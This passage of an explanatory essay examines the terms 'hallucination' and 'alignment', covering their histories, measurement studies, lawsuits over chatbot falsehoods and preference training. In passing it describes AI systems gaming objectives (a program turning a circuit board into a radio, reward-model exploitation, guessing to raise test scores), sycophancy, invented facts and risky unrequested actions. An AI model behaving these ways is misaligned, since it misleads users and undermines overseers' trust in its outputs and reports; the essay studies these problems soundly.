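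Ajinomoto had an obvious commercial interest. According to market research quoted in *Is MSG still controversial?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026), 45% of American consumers still avoided MSG in 2025. Some food companies have reduced the MSG in their recipes.

A Merriam-Webster editor replied that nobody had complained about the entry before and that the company would review it, according to NextShark's *The Dictionary Definition of ‘Chinese Restaurant Syndrome’ is Total BS*. Within months, Merriam-Webster had labelled the term "dated" and "offensive", noted that later research had failed to establish a link between MSG and the symptoms, and added a cross-reference to "MSG symptom complex". Another editor, quoted in Associated Press' *Merriam-Webster revises ‘Chinese restaurant syndrome’ entry*, described such revisions as part of an ongoing process. On its website, quoted by AsAmNews (2020), Ajinomoto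 says it "convinced" the dictionary. Given the sequence of events, the campaign likely at least prompted the review.

The revision corrected the old definition's main error, which was to present MSG as the established cause. The new note slightly overstates the opposite view unless readers take it to refer to the amounts in ordinary food. FASEB had proposed the term "MSG symptom complex", which avoids the reference to restaurants in "Chinese restaurant syndrome" but still implies that MSG is the cause. Kwok's own phrase, "a strange syndrome", assumed less about the cause than either term.

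Ajinomoto also argued that the old term was discriminatory. Blind trials cannot test this claim the way they test safety, but there is some evidence for it. Axios reports that many Chinese restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area lost business or faced harassment, and some put up "No MSG" signs. In a survey Ajinomoto conducted with the polling company YouGov, about 20% of Americans said they avoided Chinese food entirely because of MSG. According to Distillations, Americans had eaten MSG in canned soups and TV dinners for decades before they panicked about it in Chinese food. Prejudice would explain this, but people may also not have known they were eating MSG, because manufacturers had added it quietly.

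In 2024, with Ajinomoto's support, chefs, dietitians and other food professionals asked the New England Journal of Medicine to address its part in spreading the name. One signatory was a contractor for Ajinomoto. Kenney asked an Ajinomoto executive about conflicts of interest and about the company's financial role in such campaigns, but the executive did not answer the second question. Ajinomoto should have been more open, but its silence does not change the trial results.

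### Why outsiders could check the claim

Kwok's symptoms started within 20 minutes and ended within about two hours, so researchers could give the same person MSG one day and a placebo another, avoiding most of the differences between people that complicate other health studies. Many people who believed they were sensitive were willing to take part, so the trials could include those who seemed most likely to react. The trials were also cheap, and because MSG is an ordinary seasoning, a sceptic could run one without the manufacturer's permission or data. In contrast, only investigators with special access could examine Toyota's software. Several groups in different countries ran trials, and their results agree fairly well on the effect of large doses. Similarly, anyone who doubts an AI company's claim that its chatbot rarely invents court cases can ask it legal questions and look up the citations.

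Harms that take decades to appear are much harder to check. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for 30 years, so researchers had to compare smokers with non-smokers who also differed in other ways, and the tobacco companies could exploit the remaining doubt while the evidence accumulated. MSG's long-term effects are less certain than its immediate ones for similar reasons. A two-hour trial cannot show whether years of eating MSG raise blood pressure or cause weight gain, however well the researchers disguise the taste. A study that followed 1,227 Chinese adults for five years found that blood pressure rose more among those with a high MSG intake, but the researchers had estimated each person's intake from the whole household's use. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that there is some evidence that more than 3 grams a day may raise blood pressure. Studies of MSG and weight gain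 conflict.

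## “Hallucination”: the name for false output

"Hallucination" usually means chatbot output that looks plausible but is untrue, such as an invented court case. The word was in use long before researchers agreed on what it covered. AI companies helped to spread it, and some used it in their advertising. Some critics believe that companies chose the word to excuse their products, but the history does not support the idea that they coined it.

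### From misread texts to invented faces

In *Why “Hallucination”?*, Pearson (2024) traces the word back to a 1982 report in which John Tait criticised FRUMP, an early text-reading program. The program sometimes matched a text to a pattern it was built to find, regardless of what the text said. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". He wrote that he could not call a system robust if it produced complete misanalyses without any sign of difficulty. He thought it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

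Researchers who worked with images used "hallucination" for something they wanted. In a 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness proposed a neural network that would clean up pictures of fingerprints so that computers could match them. In the first stage, which he called "hallucination", a network turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. He would then modify the network so that it turned a noisy picture of a real print into a similar but clean one. In 1999, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described a program that enlarged small, blurry pictures of faces by adding pixels typical of faces, which they called "in effect, hallucinated". In this usage, every added pixel was a hallucination, even if it matched the real face.

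Popular histories of the term often begin later. Ben Zimmer, a linguist who writes for the Wall Street Journal, pointed to a May 2015 blog post in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models can "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Researchers working with Google used the word in a 2018 paper on machine translation. Neither company coined the term, though these examples can give that impression. Tait had used it 33 years before Karpathy's post, and Karpathy published the post months before he and others announced OpenAI. Pearson does not show that the later researchers got the word from the earlier ones, and several of them may have hit on the same metaphor independently.

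The Google paper warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a translation system or give them "a false sense of confidence in a very incorrect translation". Pearson notes that the sentence mentions the loss of trust before the harm to the user. Even so, it warns of a fault in the product and would do little to excuse it.

Critics of Google were also using the word. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (March 2018) cited a Wired article whose headline said that AI had "a hallucination problem". The article was about attackers who subtly change an image or a sound so that software detects things that are not there. Language Log pointed out that Google Translate produced "spectacular hallucinations" without any attack, from random strings of vowels or banging on a Thai keyboard. The blog attributed these to a lack of common sense in the underlying methods.

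### Klein's charge

The writer Naomi Klein argued that "hallucinate" was the term the "architects and boosters of generative AI have settled on" for their machines' mistakes. In her view, the word let them admit to errors while supporting the industry's favourite myth, that the industry was creating a mind. Pearson found this argument so satisfying that he suspected himself of confirmation bias and looked for the early papers. He objects that Klein treats the word's usefulness to promoters as the reason researchers adopted it.

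The early papers show that the word was not invented to sell chatbots. But Klein's phrase, as Pearson quotes it, is about who "settled on" the word. Tait's report is not evidence of who did, because a company may adopt an old word for new reasons, as Cephalon did with "pseudoaddiction".

The best evidence on how the word spread comes from *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), which searched 14 databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023 and found 333 that defined AI hallucination in connection with language models. Hardly any definitions appeared outside computer science before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Afterwards, researchers in medicine and many other fields began to define the term. The recent press articles the paper collected were mainly interviews in which the chief executives of big technology companies discussed how they would prevent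 hallucinations. "Hallucinate" became a word of the year for 2023, and Dictionary.com reported a 46% rise in searches for it.

Executives helped spread the word "hallucination", along with academics and reporters, but OpenAI used plainer language in warnings to its own users. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reproduces several. The launch announcement said that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and in 2023 a line below the text box warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". These were the obvious places to replace "incorrect" with a gentler word if the company had wanted to. Pearson's history also contains nothing comparable to Cephalon's talking points, which a company wrote to prepare other people to use a term. On this evidence, companies repeated a word that was already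 in circulation. They may have liked it because it was forgiving, but nobody has documented that.

### Perception, exceptions and blame

The psychiatrist Østergaard and a colleague argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that AI cannot hallucinate because it has no sensory perceptions, and that calling its errors hallucinations stigmatises people with schizophrenia by linking their illness to a machine's faults. Many AI researchers accept the first point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, concedes that the errors differ "fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

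In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an appropriate stimulus. Neither main kind of AI error fits this definition. A program that misreads a document, as FRUMP did, is responding to a stimulus. A chatbot that invents somebody's birthday does so without one, but it does not perceive anything.

Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, whom Pearson follows here, object that "hallucination" presents false output as an exception. People who hallucinate see what is there most of the time. A language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by generating likely text, so no separate faculty breaks down when a sentence is false. Pearson would therefore rather apply the word to everything the system produces, as Baker and Kanade did.

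A language model produces true and false answers by the same process, but its error rate can still vary widely. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often in their training text, such as Einstein's birthday, but often make them about obscure people. People who rely on chatbots need a word specifically for the false answers.

The third objection is that the word draws attention away from whoever built the system. This objection has some merit, but Tait used the word while blaming the design. He thought the real fault was that FRUMP's bad analyses looked just like its good ones. Only experiments can show whether the label makes readers more forgiving.

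### "Confabulation", "fabrication" and "bullshit"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose "confabulation" for its 2024 profile on generative AI, a voluntary guide to managing the technology's risks. Doctors use the word for false accounts that patients, often with brain damage, give to fill gaps in their memory without meaning to deceive. The term avoids implying that the model perceives things, but it still compares the model's errors to illness. It also implies that the model lacks the relevant information, although the same model often answers correctly when the user rewords the question. "Confabulation" has not displaced "hallucination" in research papers, advertisements or court documents.

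*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of the researchers in one survey preferred the term "fabrication". Maleki and colleagues also favour it, because it has no link to mental illness. The word describes an invented court case well, but it fits less well when a model repeats a myth from its training text, since the model did not invent the myth. It can also suggest intent, as in "fabricated evidence", which implies that the machine is to blame.

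Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed "bullshit", meaning the speech of someone who wants to sound right and is indifferent to whether they are right. This fairly describes a model trained only to imitate text. Developers then train their models further, partly to reduce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was accurate. "Indifferent" may therefore be too strong for a finished chatbot. The word "bullshit" also applies to true answers as much as to false ones, so a hospital that wanted to measure how often a system misreports patients' allergies would still need another term.

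### What hallucination researchers counted

Kim and colleagues examined how much the loose meaning of "hallucination" has affected research. They audited 91 text-related papers that had the word in their titles and were published from 2021 to 2025 at five leading conferences. About 40% of the papers counted any factual error as a hallucination, even if the model had expressed it tentatively. Another 35% counted only confident or plausible errors. A further 21% used the word for output that departed from a source document, and the remaining 4% used it for output that contradicted itself.

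They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small and self-selected, but the gap between what these researchers recommend and what they do is too large to be explained by a few careless respondents.

Kim and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and sorting them with a "re-elicitation test". The researcher rewords the question without adding hints, and may also vary the instructions or the settings that control how the model picks its words. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. If no version produces the right answer,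 the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs more information or more training. The labels became fairly stable with about ten rewordings.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly, 18 confidently but wrongly, and the other 12 with "I don't know". The researcher then rewords the 18 questions. The model gets 11 of them right at least once and never gets the other seven right, which is close to the proportions Kim and colleagues found.

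| What counts as a hallucination | Number of answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything other than a correct answer | 18 confident errors and 12 "I don't know" | 30% |
| Confident errors only | 18 | 18% |
| Confident errors that a rewording corrects (semantic illusions) | 11 | 11% |
| Confident errors that no rewording corrects (confabulations) | 7 | 7% |

A company could report 30% one year and 18% the next without changing its model. The split also suggests different repairs, since better instructions might fix many of the 11, while the seven may require a search tool. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether rewording the prompt would be enough.

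Kim and colleagues' formal rule is odder than their summary of it, because it labels a question by the responses to all its versions. If at least one version produces "I don't know" and none produces the right answer, the question counts as uncertainty, even when the original answer was a confident error. Suppose the researcher adds an instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty, and the model does so at least once for six of the seven confabulations. Only 11 semantic illusions and one confabulation remain, so the hallucination rate drops from 18% to 12%, although the original 18 answers are still wrong. In the experiments, such an instruction cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of the questions that the models had first failed to answer correctly. The rule can also raise the rate. If the original response was "I don't know" and a rewording produces the right answer, the question counts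 as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination, although the model never stated anything false.

The test also sets a low bar for concluding that a model "knows" something, since one right answer is enough. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer. A model that picked at random from five plausible answers would have an 89% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and say that further rewordings can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but not the reverse.

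They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using trivia questions and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods use signs of uncertainty to give each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1. Without the invitation to admit uncertainty, the average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Methods presented as hallucination detectors tended to give the highest scores to answers that already warned the reader. The scores varied so much between methods that the gap between 0.61 and 0.54 means little by itself. The difference in correction was much clearer. When these methods flagged a semantic illusion, they corrected it about 30% of the time, compared with 4% for a confabulation. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better, but still corrected only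 about 20% of confabulations.

Sharing the vivid name "hallucination" made it easy to compare rates that measured different things, but the evidence here doesn't show that the word caused the confusion. Researchers could have given any word four definitions, and they have already used "confabulation" in more than one sense.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues give the fullest explanation of hallucination to come from a lab, and they make it sound quite ordinary. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones that rarely appear in that text. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays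 wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Developers could train a model to avoid these errors by responding "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

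In the example above, a second model might guess on the 12 questions where the first one wrote "I don't know" and get three right. It would score 73 to the first model's 70, but it would give 27 false answers instead of 18.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, each error loses one point, so the cautious model scores 70 − 18 = 52 and the guesser 73 − 27 = 46, which reverses their ranking.

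This is close to what Tait wanted from FRUMP in 1982. It also undercuts the mystique that Klein complained about, since the paper describes hallucinations as errors that "need not be mysterious". But it spreads responsibility widely by attributing the problem to the tests that "the field" uses. That is only partly fair, because although outside researchers wrote many of these benchmarks, each lab decides what to reward in training and which scores to advertise. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether developers would train their models differently if the grading changed.

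### The Texas settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same number. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain its performance claims more clearly and to tell customers how its products could cause harm.

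Such a low rate is very hard to verify. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also need to know what "severe" meant, and whether the rate was per summary or per statement. The company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so the advertised rate, if it was per summary, would mean fewer than about 54 severe errors among them.

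The word "hallucination" probably made little difference to the outcome. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General used "error rate" and "severe hallucination rate" as alternatives, and a false error rate would have been just as deceptive. The lack of a definition mattered more. After the settlement, the company said it was developing a system for classifying hallucinations by risk, which the industry still lacked. Hospitals therefore had no common standard for checking the advertisement.

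### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Companies also used the word to market legal research tools. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database for relevant documents and then gives them to a language model along with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) that the marketing often left the word undefined.

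They tested three of these tools, and GPT-4 for comparison, on more than 200 legal questions that they had registered in advance. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of either of the other two.

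A tool could keep its hallucination rate down by not answering. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions. If it hallucinated on about 17% of all the questions, more than two in five of its complete answers were wrong. LexisNexis's tool did best, with 65% of its answers accurate.

In a trial before the main test, the LexisNexis tool applied a standard for abortion laws from the *Casey* decision, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer was wrong about the law, but *Casey* is a real case, so a link to it would satisfy a narrow reading of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The advertisement is a clear example of strategic polysemy, because it could be literally accurate and still mislead a lawyer who took "hallucination-free" in its everyday sense and expected a correct answer.

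The word itself probably mattered here. Few lawyers would have believed a promise of "error-free" legal research. "Hallucination-free" sounded more modest and technical, and the seller could say it covered only invented citations. But Magesh and colleagues did not ask lawyers how they understood the phrase, so its effect on buyers is a guess. The rates they measured are for products from 2024, which the companies have had more than two years to improve.

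### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, had just filed. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In a new conversation, he pasted only a web address. ChatGPT first replied that it had no access to the internet, but when he kept trying, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The real complaint was against Washington State's attorney general and did not involve Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation.

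Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on three independent grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault under either the negligence standard or the stricter one for public figures, and that he had no damages to recover. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual harm.

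The first ground relied heavily on OpenAI's warnings, which many people afterwards described as warnings about hallucination. Whitford (2025) did so in the headline *OpenAI’s 'hallucination' warnings helped sink radio host’s US defamation claims*, and OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, wrote that the company "meticulously warns users of the risks of hallucination". But the warnings OpenAI quoted in its brief used the words "mistakes" and "inaccurate information". Cason's order, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), also referred to "factually inaccurate information". The plain wording probably helped OpenAI more than "hallucination" would have, since users can understand it without technical knowledge.

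"Hallucination" entered the case mainly through OpenAI's expert witness, who said that all the major models then available to the public could produce such errors and that the company had gone "to great lengths to reduce hallucination". Cason accepted this when she considered fault, partly because Walters offered no evidence against it. The term may have helped to present the false accusation as a known limitation of a whole technology, but the same testimony would have made that point using only the word "errors". Walters used harsher words in his brief, which said that OpenAI "spits out lies" and compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who adds that the story may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. This did not help him, because the only person who read the false accusation had not believed it.

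The ruling leaves harder cases open. Goldman points out that a leading company like OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make things up, and Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how careful it had been. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects disclaimers to become less persuasive as people come to trust AI and rely on it at work. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false accusation would have a much stronger claim than Walters, whatever the developer called the error.

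## “Alignment”: from superintelligence to product training

When Anthropic assesses the "alignment" of a new model, it counts fewer hallucinations as an improvement. The researchers who adopted the word in 2014, at a university and a non-profit institute, were mostly concerned with how to ensure that future machines more intelligent than people would pursue goals that are good for people. AI labs later applied the word to training chatbots, without giving up the older meaning.

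### How the term spread outside the labs

The online discussion *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of "the value alignment problem". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent machines, adopted the term at about the same time. According to a participant in another discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's drafts used "Friendly AI" on October 23 and "aligned AI" by November 20. It is unclear who coined the term. The participant recalled that Russell had suggested it to MIRI, but when someone else asked Russell at an event, he said he had not coined it.

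Non-profits also cared how the word sounded. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an archived encyclopedia page, compares aligning an AI to pointing a rocket in the right direction, and notes that the rival term "control problem" can sound adversarial. "Alignment" then spread in 2018 through a newsletter and a website, the Alignment Forum, and in 2020 through Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. The labs had some part in this early history, since Paul Christiano, who proposed an influential definition in 2018, also worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its best-known paper on alignment.

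### Three early definitions

Russell explained the problem in an essay for Edge. AI researchers had usually taken a machine's utility function, the rule it uses to score possible outcomes, as given and worked on maximising it. Russell objected that even a superb maximiser makes terrible decisions if its function is "not well aligned with human values". For example, a machine whose function scored outcomes only by the number of paper clips might turn all the matter it could reach into paper clips.

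Russell proposed having machines learn people's values by watching them. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner values coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. He expected household robots and self-driving cars to need this ability, so from the start his version of the problem covered more than superintelligence.

Russell's definition covers whether a machine has the right goals, but not whether it pursues them reliably. MIRI left "value" out of its own term because it did not want people to mistake learning values for the whole problem. Its research plan, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), defined an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Designers would have to specify those goals formally, build a system that pursued them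 dependably, and ensure that it cooperated when people corrected their mistakes.

Soares and Fallenstein did not think any amount of testing could establish alignment. They described a program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They argued that designers need to understand why a system will behave well in situations they have not imagined. MIRI's definition excludes every system less intelligent than people, and it does not specify which goals are beneficial. According to a footnote, "human interests" should be the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and perhaps machines.

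Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, proposed a narrower definition, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. Christiano would still call an assistant aligned if it bought apples for an employer who prefers oranges, as long as it was mistaken about the employer's tastes and was trying to buy what the employer wanted.

Christiano's definition leaves out the AI's competence, what people ought to want, and precautions such as confining a badly motivated AI to a secure computer. It also allows an AI to be perfectly aligned with a criminal. He called it "extremely imprecise" because it was unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something, and even less clear what it means for a person to want something. He later used the more specific term "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

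### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of confidence, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, and refuses to help build a bomb.

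Under this definition, an ordinary chatbot could be more or less aligned, and anyone could examine it by asking questions. Askell and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had lacked a general-purpose AI to experiment on, but that with large language models, researchers no longer had this excuse. They shared the concern that much more capable systems might pose different problems, but thought aligning existing models was the best starting point. If researchers kept failing even at that, it would be a reason for more caution in building larger models.

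Askell and colleagues first tried a very simple technique. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed these before the user's request. This made the models better at picking the preferable answer in tests of the three criteria. The team warned that such a prompt might produce only an "honest-seeming facade", for example by leading a model to imply that it could book a flight.

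They considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction, but left it out. It resembles one of MIRI's three challenges. In an appendix, they said their account did not settle whom an AI should be aligned with, or how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

### How preference training works

Labs pursued this kind of alignment mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and trained the model in three steps.

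1. Labellers wrote good responses to users' requests and to requests of their own. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests.
2. For about 33,000 requests, labellers ranked between four and nine responses written by models. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. A second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any response a score.
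3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

If one response scores *d* points higher than another, the reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

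A model trained to maximise the score may learn to produce strange responses that the reward model scores too highly. OpenAI therefore lowered the score when the model moved too far from its behaviour after the first step. The training also made the model worse at some standard benchmarks, a side effect known as an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced this effect by continuing to train the model on ordinary text at the same time.

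### What InstructGPT's evaluators preferred

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's output to that of the full-sized GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Results on the other measures were mixed, and some support one sense of "aligned" but not another.

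| Result for InstructGPT, compared with GPT-3 | Does what the user wants (Christiano) | Helpful, honest and harmless (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers preferred its output 85% of the time | Supports it, if labellers guessed users' wishes correctly | Supports "helpful" |
| It made up information in 21% of tasks based on a supplied text, down from 41% | Weak support, since the cause could be greater skill | Supports "honest" only in part |
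| It was about 25% less toxic when told to be respectful, but no less toxic without that instruction | Supports it | Weak support for "harmless" |
| It was much more toxic when told to be toxic | Supports it | Counts against "harmless" |
| It was no less biased on two tests of stereotypes | Little bearing | Counts against "harmless" |

Even the results in the middle column are indirect evidence, because Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, and the labellers saw only what it wrote. They also had to guess what users meant, because they had not written most of the requests themselves.

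The two definitions conflicted most clearly over toxic requests. A model that writes abuse on request is doing what its user wants, but it is not harmless. Ouyang and colleagues, who drew on both definitions, described this obedience as perhaps their models' greatest limitation. It arose partly because they had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

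These results do not show that InstructGPT was aligned in MIRI's sense. It was not smarter than people, and nobody had the kind of formal understanding that Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

### Alignment in recent system cards

Labs now report alignment results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model follows the company's written principles more closely than its predecessor did, resists misuse better and takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative. Anthropic also reports that the model hallucinates less and is less sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). It concludes that Sonnet 5 still falls short of the "levels of alignment" of its more capable models.

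A model that takes risky actions nobody requested is close to what worried MIRI, but hallucination is different. Some false answers resemble the assistant's mistake about apples, which Christiano did not count as misalignment. Others may result from training that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued. Assessing both kinds of behaviour together makes products easier to compare, but the overall result could improve only because a model invents fewer facts.

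The category's boundaries are also partly a matter of convention. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has separate headings for child safety and for attacks on AI agents. Resisting a malicious user therefore counts towards alignment, while resisting a malicious instruction hidden in a web page may come under another heading.

Anthropic uses "alignment" in a more ominous sense when it evaluates catastrophic risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company judged Fable 5 to pose "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties. The card for Fable 5.1 discusses alignment risks alongside chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. This usage is much closer to the 2014 meaning. A lab could reduce sycophancy without changing this risk, so readers need to know which kind of alignment has improved.

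### A broad word and narrow tests

InstructGPT supports LaCroix and colleagues' complaint that "alignment" implies harmony with human values while developers measure something much narrower. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model, but honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what it says, and they could not tell what a model believed. They measured truthfulness instead, and admitted that their two measures captured only a small part of truthfulness. They also stopped asking labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content.

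OpenAI disclosed this in a section of the paper called "Who are we aligning to?", where it explains that the model reflects the preferences of a particular group rather than "human values". The charge of evasion is therefore weaker against the researchers than against anyone who repeats "alignment" without that explanation. But few people remembered the explanation, just as few remembered the 1964 committee's caution about "habituation".

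The older word for unintended behaviour, "bug", meant a defect in a program's logic or specification. LaCroix and colleagues connect the switch to "misalignment" with a change in practice, from debugging a system before release to managing its behaviour afterwards. "Bug" usefully implies that the developer should fix the problem. It suits language models less well, because their unwanted behaviour usually comes from training rather than from a line of code that someone could correct.

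In one passage, Ouyang and colleagues called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next piece of text on a web page, while customers wanted it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. In this usage, the fault lies in a goal that the developer chose. The phrase "a misaligned model" is vaguer and can suggest that the machine has bad intentions of its own.

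The best defence of the labs' usage is that training chatbots is a limited version of the original problem. In both cases, developers want a system to do what people intend but can specify that only imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems build on human feedback, and that developers can learn which methods work by testing them on real products. They conceded that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. One likely problem is that people cannot reliably rank answers they cannot check.

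Anthropic's researchers also worried, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that would appear in subtler situations. If so, good scores on current tests would be poor evidence about how more powerful systems would behave.

A shared word may also have helped recruit researchers. By 2022 OpenAI had an "Alignment team", which produced InstructGPT, and people who had come to the subject because they worried about superintelligence could work on existing models. But models improved and funding grew in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the word contributed.

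The labs had a commercial reason to do this work whatever they called it. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, which was 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly train models on human data to suit their own products, without aiming to advance alignment.

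### Separate research communities

Researchers outside the labs disagree about the word too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves. To find out how separate the two communities are, they searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

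They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. For the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authoring collaborations were within the same community.

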